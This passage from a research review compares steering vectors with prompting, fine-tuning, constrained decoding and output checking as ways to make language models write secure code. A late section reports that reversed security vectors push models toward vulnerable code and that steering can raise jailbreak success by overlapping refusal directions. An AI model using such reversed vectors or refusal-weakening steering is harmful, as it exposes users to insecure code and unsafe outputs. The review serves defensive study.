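But this experiment only read the activations of finished programs. In the generation test, the evaluator checked each program only for the vulnerability category its prompt targeted. If a prompt targeted weak hashing, for example, a hard-coded password in the program would not have affected its score. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a model has to avoid several flaws in the same program.

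### Leaving out the target language and category

A shared direction would be most useful if it also worked for flaws and languages missing from the data used to build it. Lu and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the direction after leaving out the target language, the target category, or both. To steer a model writing Python programs that hash data, for example, the strictest version used no Python programs and no hash function fixes in any language. They repeated the SVD and component selection each time, for all 40 combinations.

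Each cell gives the gain over the unsteered model in the security rate, then in the secure-valid rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Nothing left out | Language left out | Category left out | Both left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.00 / 9.67 | 15.00 / 9.80 | 13.20 / 8.57 | 13.42 / 9.05 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 10.42 / 5.20 | 9.53 / 5.05 | 8.27 / 4.40 | 8.02 / 4.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.80 / 5.70 | 11.37 / 5.98 | 10.20 / 5.65 | 9.88 / 5.60 |
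| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.28 / 2.32 | 5.02 / 1.77 | 3.87 / 1.57 | 4.47 / 1.62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6.85 / 5.03 | 5.10 / 2.82 | 6.53 / 4.18 | 6.73 / 4.58 |

With both left out, the security rate still rose by 4.47 to 13.42 points, 77 to 98% of the original gain. SVEN lost much more of its effect on new classes, and SafeCoder lost nearly all of it.

To see how this can happen, suppose the activations in the vector example have a fifth number, and a fix missing from the data has the repair vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 3). The average of the other three fixes points along (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the new repair vector is about 0.16, which comes entirely from the first number, the only one they share. Averaging over more categories shrinks the parts specific to each one, so the shared part stands out more.

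The exclusions were incomplete because the researchers used all the data to choose the layer and calculate σ. This probably made little difference, because both are single numbers for each model and the relationships among the repair vectors were almost identical in the neighbouring layers.

A more serious limitation is that the excluded category was often very similar to others that remained. The fix for a constant key, initialisation vector or salt is to use a random value. The fixes for hash functions and message authentication codes both replace an outdated algorithm, usually with one based on SHA-256. Excluding salts therefore leaves two categories with nearly the same fix, and Lu and colleagues did not exclude such groups together. No other category in the dataset is that similar to encryption modes, but the published gains are averages over all 40 combinations, so they don't show the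 results for encryption modes when that category was excluded.

All ten categories also involve choosing a recommended algorithm, setting or source for a value. CrypSteer doesn't test flaws such as out-of-bounds reads or SQL injection, which need other kinds of fixes. It also doesn't measure how the vector affects programs without cryptography.

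## When is steering a better choice than prompting, fine-tuning or checking the output?

Developers can also get safer code by naming the risks in the prompt, fine-tuning the model, controlling which tokens it picks, or checking the finished program. Steering is most attractive to a developer who runs an open-weight model, wants its first suggestion to be usable, and finds that security instructions in the prompt make the model write worse code.

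| Approach | Access needed | Preparation | Extra work during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text only | A list of risks, or a model that predicts them | Longer prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Secure and vulnerable programs, and a training run | Usually none |
| Constrained decoding | Token probabilities | Required and banned phrases for each task | A search over several candidates |
| Steering vector | Activations | Contrastive pairs, a layer and a strength | One vector addition per token |
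| Checking and revising | Finished code | An analyzer, tests or a reviewer | A check, and often a second attempt |

### Prompting

Yan and Yao compare steering most directly with prompting. Their hint prompts list pitfalls for the relevant vulnerability class and ask the model to avoid them. They tested these hints on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with a fine-tuned version of the model. The table gives the vulnerability rate (V), the correctness rate (C) and the score C(1 − V), all in percent.

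| Class | Hints, V / C | Fine-tuning, V / C | Score, original | Score, hints | Score, fine-tuning | Score, DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | 21.4 / 51.4 | 25.7 / 52.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 15.7 / 86.3 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 40.7 | 72.8 | 21.3 | 79.1 |
| CWE-94, code injection | 25.5 / 13.7 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 | 17.2 |
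| CWE-295, certificate validation | 9.8 / 33.3 | 19.6 / 51.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 | 41.0 | 56.0 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 11.8 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 45.1 | 20.8 | 13.8 | 34.5 | 94.1 |
| Average | 16.8 / 40.1 | 37.3 / 44.7 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 27.4 | 57.9 |

The hints lowered the average vulnerability rate from 41.9% to 16.8%, close to DuoSteer's 15.8%. But correctness fell to 40.1% with hints, while it rose to 65.2% with DuoSteer. On unsafe deserialization, only eight of the 51 programs written with hints did what the task required. Yan and Yao suspect that hints can lead a model to attempt defensive code that it fails to write correctly. The comparison gives DuoSteer an advantage, though, because the researchers tuned its settings for each class on the test tasks.

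Yan and Yao also examined whether hints and steering change the model in the same way. For each class, they took the prompts where hints had turned a vulnerable program into a secure one and measured how the hints shifted the output of the most influential attention head. The shift was much larger than the normal variation between prompts, but almost perpendicular to the security vector (cosine similarity between −0.02 and 0.02). They conclude that the two methods affect different parts of the model's computation.

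This measurement covers one head per class, whereas DuoSteer steers dozens. A head's output has 128 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.09 or -0.09, so a value near zero is unremarkable. Even with a cosine near zero, the two shifts could have similar effects in later layers.

Combining hints with DuoSteer gave mixed results. The combination scored 47.4 on path traversal and 18.9 on code injection, slightly better than either method alone, but the path traversal score was still below the original model's 48.9. On unsafe deserialization, it scored 52.6, far above hints alone but far below DuoSteer alone. It also did worse than DuoSteer alone on the other two classes. The researchers kept the steering strengths they had chosen for ordinary prompts, so retuning might have helped.

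Hints like these require someone to know which flaw a task invites. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, leave that to a language model. Their method, BRACE, works in two steps:

1. A selector model reads the task and predicts which CWEs could arise. BRACE discards any that are not in its catalogue.
2. BRACE adds the catalogue's descriptions and remedies for those CWEs to the prompt, and the code model writes the program.

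Across six open-weight and six commercial models, BRACE raised the share of secure code on tasks from CyberNative to 91.2%, versus 33.9% with a general instruction to write secure code. Prompts that named random CWEs reached only 44.2%, while prompts that gave the predicted CWEs' names and numbers without descriptions reached 88.0%. The models evidently had the knowledge to avoid many of these flaws once the prompt named them. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, likewise found secure-coding knowledge in all the systems it tested, but cautions that this knowledge doesn't guarantee secure code.

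BRACE raised the average joint rate on CWEval from 49.7% to 69.6%. SCS-Code gained at most 3.3 points on the same benchmark, but it was tested on much weaker models, so these figures don't show which method is better. Xu and colleagues list SVEN and SafeCoder among the baselines, but no steering vectors.

Whether prompting or steering is better can also depend on how many attempts a developer makes. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* compares SCS-Code with a comment that emphasises security on CWEval. Each cell below gives the percentage chance that a single attempt is both correct and secure, then the chance that at least one of ten attempts is.

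| Model | Neither | Comment | SCS-Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 / 30.6 | 13.0 / 36.1 | 16.8 / 38.3 | 13.9 / 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.8 / 37.0 | 17.0 / 40.7 | 20.1 / 42.7 | 19.7 / 44.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0 / 38.9 | 13.1 / 51.0 | 20.1 / 41.7 | 15.2 / 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 / 35.8 | 11.8 / 46.3 | 18.9 / 39.0 | 12.8 / 47.4 |

With one attempt, SCS-Code did best on every model. With ten attempts, the comment beat SCS-Code on CodeLlama and Mistral, and combining the two did best on three of the four models. The comment leads to many useless outputs but also to some good ones that the model would otherwise rarely write. A developer with reliable tests can pick out the good ones, but someone who accepts the first suggestion is better off with SCS-Code.

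### Fine-tuning

SafeCoder, a 2024 fine-tuning method, trains a model on either an ordinary instruction example or a security example at each step, so the model learns to write secure code while learning to follow instructions.

The security examples were hard to find. Jingxuan He and colleagues started with 145 million changes to public GitHub projects, and filtering by keyword and size left about 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of these and confirmed 1,211 security fixes. After balancing and cleaning, 465 examples remained, which they combined with SVEN's 803 pairs.

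SafeCoder improved security more when it trained only on the tokens that differ between secure and vulnerable programs, and when it learned from the vulnerable programs as well as the secure ones. On the small general-purpose model Phi-2, the security rate was 90.9% with the full method, 80.3% without the masks that select those tokens, and 79.0% without the loss on vulnerable code. Across six models, adding SafeCoder to instruction tuning lowered pass@1 on HumanEval by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

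He and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with SVEN's training approach, using the same data. They adapted SVEN by applying it to models already trained to follow instructions, and tried eight KL loss weights from 0.2 to 25.6. Settings that made SVEN's code more secure tended to make it less correct, while SafeCoder did well on both. He and colleagues attribute SVEN's trade-off to its conflicting objectives, since its security losses change the model's behaviour while the KL loss penalises change. SafeCoder instead preserves the model's general abilities by training them alongside security.

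But many developers download a model that is already instruction-tuned, and He and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCoder doesn't address this case. Developers can add a steering vector to such a model without training it further.

Fine-tuning an already tuned model can work badly. For comparison with DuoSteer, Yan and Yao fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 secure and correct programs, which took about 18 minutes on four GPUs. The average vulnerability rate fell by less than 5 points, and the model became more vulnerable in two of the five vulnerability classes. However, this was a weak form of fine-tuning. It used no vulnerable programs or masks, both of which had clearly helped SafeCoder, and it produced one model for all five classes, whereas DuoSteer had separate settings for each.

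SCS-Code's comparison with SafeCoder has a similar weakness, because the researchers had the models complete code, while SafeCoder trains them to follow instructions. On CWEval, CodeLlama-7B had a joint rate of 19.0% by itself, 20.1% with SCS-Code and only 4.6% with SafeCoder.

Fine-tuning looks better than steering on vulnerability classes in its training data, where SafeCoder brought security rates to about 90%. Those tests didn't check whether the same programs worked. Still, if a company has good examples of the flaws it cares about and plans to use one model for a long time, a training run may be worth the cost.

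### Controlling the choice of tokens

Some methods leave the model's activations alone and intervene only when it chooses the next token from its scores, which are called logits.

With constrained decoding, a developer might require a placeholder in a database query and ban code that joins user text to the command. But the developer has to know the safe form in advance. Wendlinger and colleagues also noticed that their implementation returned no code if the output didn't satisfy the constraints.

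On CWEval, combining SCS-Code with constrained decoding, which worked best on CodeGuard+, was slightly better than SCS-Code alone on Llama-3.1-8B (17.4% to 16.8%) but slightly worse on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (19.7% to 20.1%).

CoSec replaces the hand-written rules with a second model trained on security. As Xu and colleagues describe it, CoSec uses both models' token probabilities to guide each choice toward safer code. Developers don't have to write constraints for each task, but they need to train the second model and run it during generation.

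DeepGuard combines fine-tuning with a simpler adjustment to the logits. Before generation, it estimates how secure the prompt looks on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates an amount to add to each token's logit. A prompt that scores 0.2 gets 80% of the full adjustment, and one that scores 0.9 gets 10%. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by about 2.7.

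Huang and colleagues keep this adjustment fixed while the model writes, so a token that helps on one line gets the same boost on every other line. A steering vector can affect tokens differently depending on the context, because later layers process the change together with the rest of the activation. But vectors can also promote a token where it doesn't belong, as the SQL injection vector did when it filled a command with question marks.

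### Checking and revising the output

Checking works with any model, including closed ones, and a developer can add it to any other method. *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (2026) introduces SOSecure, which finds relevant security discussions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and gives them to the model so it can revise its code. SOSecure reportedly improves substantially on prompting alone without introducing new vulnerabilities. Developers can update its advice by changing the searchable collection, without changing the model, whereas updating a steering vector requires new pairs.

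Revision can also add flaws to safe code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, a paper by Benjamin Livshits of Imperial College London, cites a study in which GPT-4o frequently did this while trying to repair its own programs. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 54.9% of code was secure when a model reviewed and revised its own draft, compared with 91.2% with BRACE.

When code comes from a closed model, an open-weight model's activations can still help check it. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* runs the finished code through an open-weight model and applies a linear probe to that model's activations. The probe is trained on pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions and tested on real vulnerabilities of types missing from those pairs. This doesn't steer the model that wrote the code, but it can help a developer identify which programs need a closer look.

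### What it takes to use steering

The first requirement for steering is access to the model's activations. A company that sells a closed model could steer it internally, but its customers can't. They can instead use prompts like BRACE's and check the output.

Steering also takes preparation for each new model. SCS-Code needs about 50 pairs, a search for the best layer and a choice of strength. To apply DuoSteer to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, Yan and Yao collected 500 security pairs and 300 correctness pairs per class, then ranked the heads again. They would have to repeat this for another class or programming language. A shared direction such as CrypSteer's avoids the need for a separate vector for each class, at least within cryptography.

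A selector like the one in BRACE might be able to choose among class-specific vectors for each task, but none of the studies discussed here tests this.

Once the vector is ready, using it adds almost no computation. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes 4,096 more. BRACE lengthens the prompt and needs an extra model call for each new task, though it can reuse the result. In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, methods that adjust token choices, including CoSec and DeepGuard, slowed generation more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

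### Large models, repositories and coding agents

The largest model in the steering experiments described here has 16 billion parameters. Wendlinger and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models, because earlier research found similar concepts in models of different sizes. Yan and Yao consider it an open question whether the heads that influence security in their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models have counterparts in models with 70 or 405 billion.

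Most of the tasks also ask for only one function, while developers often work in repositories, where a function's safety may depend on code in other files. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and revises its work over many steps. A vector added at every token would affect all of these steps, including the agent's reasoning about which command to run. It's unclear whether that would help or whether small errors would build up.

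*PRECEPT* (2026), a paper on making coding agents more secure, cites two suitable benchmarks based on real repositories, SecRepoBench and RealSec-bench, but none of the steering studies discussed here used either one. Prompting has been tested on a broader range of tasks. Xu and colleagues' experiments include the complete backend applications in BaxBench, and they also cover frontier commercial models.

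### Reversed vectors and refusals

Anyone who can add a security vector can also subtract it, and models seem easier to push toward insecure code than toward secure code. This difference appeared both in SCS-Code's multiple-choice test and in the code the models wrote. On CodeGuard+, adding the vector raised the security rate by an average of 2.7 points across six models, while subtracting it lowered the rate by 4.7 points. With CrypSteer, the corresponding changes were 9.7 and 18.3 points.

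Yan and Yao release DuoSteer for defensive use only and advise against reversing it. An attacker with full access to a model could also fine-tune it to write vulnerable code, so steering doesn't create an entirely new danger. But a reversed vector is a tiny file that leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the original release wouldn't reveal it. Testing the code the deployed system writes would be a better check.

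Steering can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for various behaviours on several families of general language models and measured how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, succeeded. Depending on the behaviour, steering increased the success rate by up to 57% or reduced it by up to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between the steering vectors and the directions in activation space that control refusal.

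If a steering vector has a cosine of −0.2 with a refusal direction, adding 10 units of it moves the model's activations 2 units away from refusal. This shift grows with steering strength, so an overlap that is harmless at low strength could matter at a higher strength.

It isn't known whether a security vector would make a model refuse more or less often. Wendlinger and colleagues found that their code security vectors were clearly separate from those for other behaviours in a two-dimensional projection, but such a projection can hide smaller overlaps. For instance, the cosine similarity between the security vector and a hallucination vector was between −0.13 and −0.31 in the three models where they measured it. Developers who steer a chat model should therefore repeat its refusal tests with the vector switched on.

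### Can steering guarantee secure code?

Livshits argues that steering can't guarantee secure code. His paper criticises having one AI system write code and others look for flaws in it, and includes SVEN's prefix among the methods that only make flaws less likely. A steered model still draws tokens from a probability distribution, so it can still produce an unsafe call. If just 1% of its programs have a flaw, and the flaws occur independently, the chance that 500 programs are all free of flaws is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

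Livshits argues that a checker doesn't solve the problem because the most damaging vulnerabilities often appear only under a rare combination of conditions. A large program has too many possible paths to test them all. Defenders have limited time and must avoid disrupting working systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as necessary. Failing to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Attackers' tools also improve, so next year's models may break code that is secure against current ones.

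Livshits prefers rules that the generated code can't break, such as automatically adding a bounds check to every array access. Such rules can be hard to enforce during generation because most models write from left to right, and an unfinished program that hasn't yet cleaned a user's input may still do so later. He therefore sees promise in diffusion models, which can generate a whole program at once and let a tool check its structure along the way. Since many security fixes change only a line or two, he expects such a tool could often repair flaws locally.

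Even a strict rule guarantees only what it covers. A bounds check on every array access prevents out-of-bounds reads but not SQL injection. A rule also doesn't ensure that the program works, and the most common failure Dai and colleagues found with constrained decoding was code that left out the risky operation.

Lowering the flaw rate can be valuable even without a guarantee that the code is secure. He et al. argue that SafeCoder can reduce both the work of fixing vulnerabilities and the risk that some reach users. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 400 of them vulnerable, and a checker catches half of the vulnerable ones. The other 200 go undetected. If steering first halves the number of vulnerable programs to 200, and the checker still catches half, 100 go undetected.

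This calculation assumes that the checker catches the same share of flaws with steering as without it. But steering might mainly remove flaws that the checker would have caught, especially if researchers used the same analyzer to build the vector. In the extreme case, steering removes exactly the 200 flaws that the checker can detect, and the 200 it can't detect remain either way. Developers would save time on repairs, but the final code would be no more secure.
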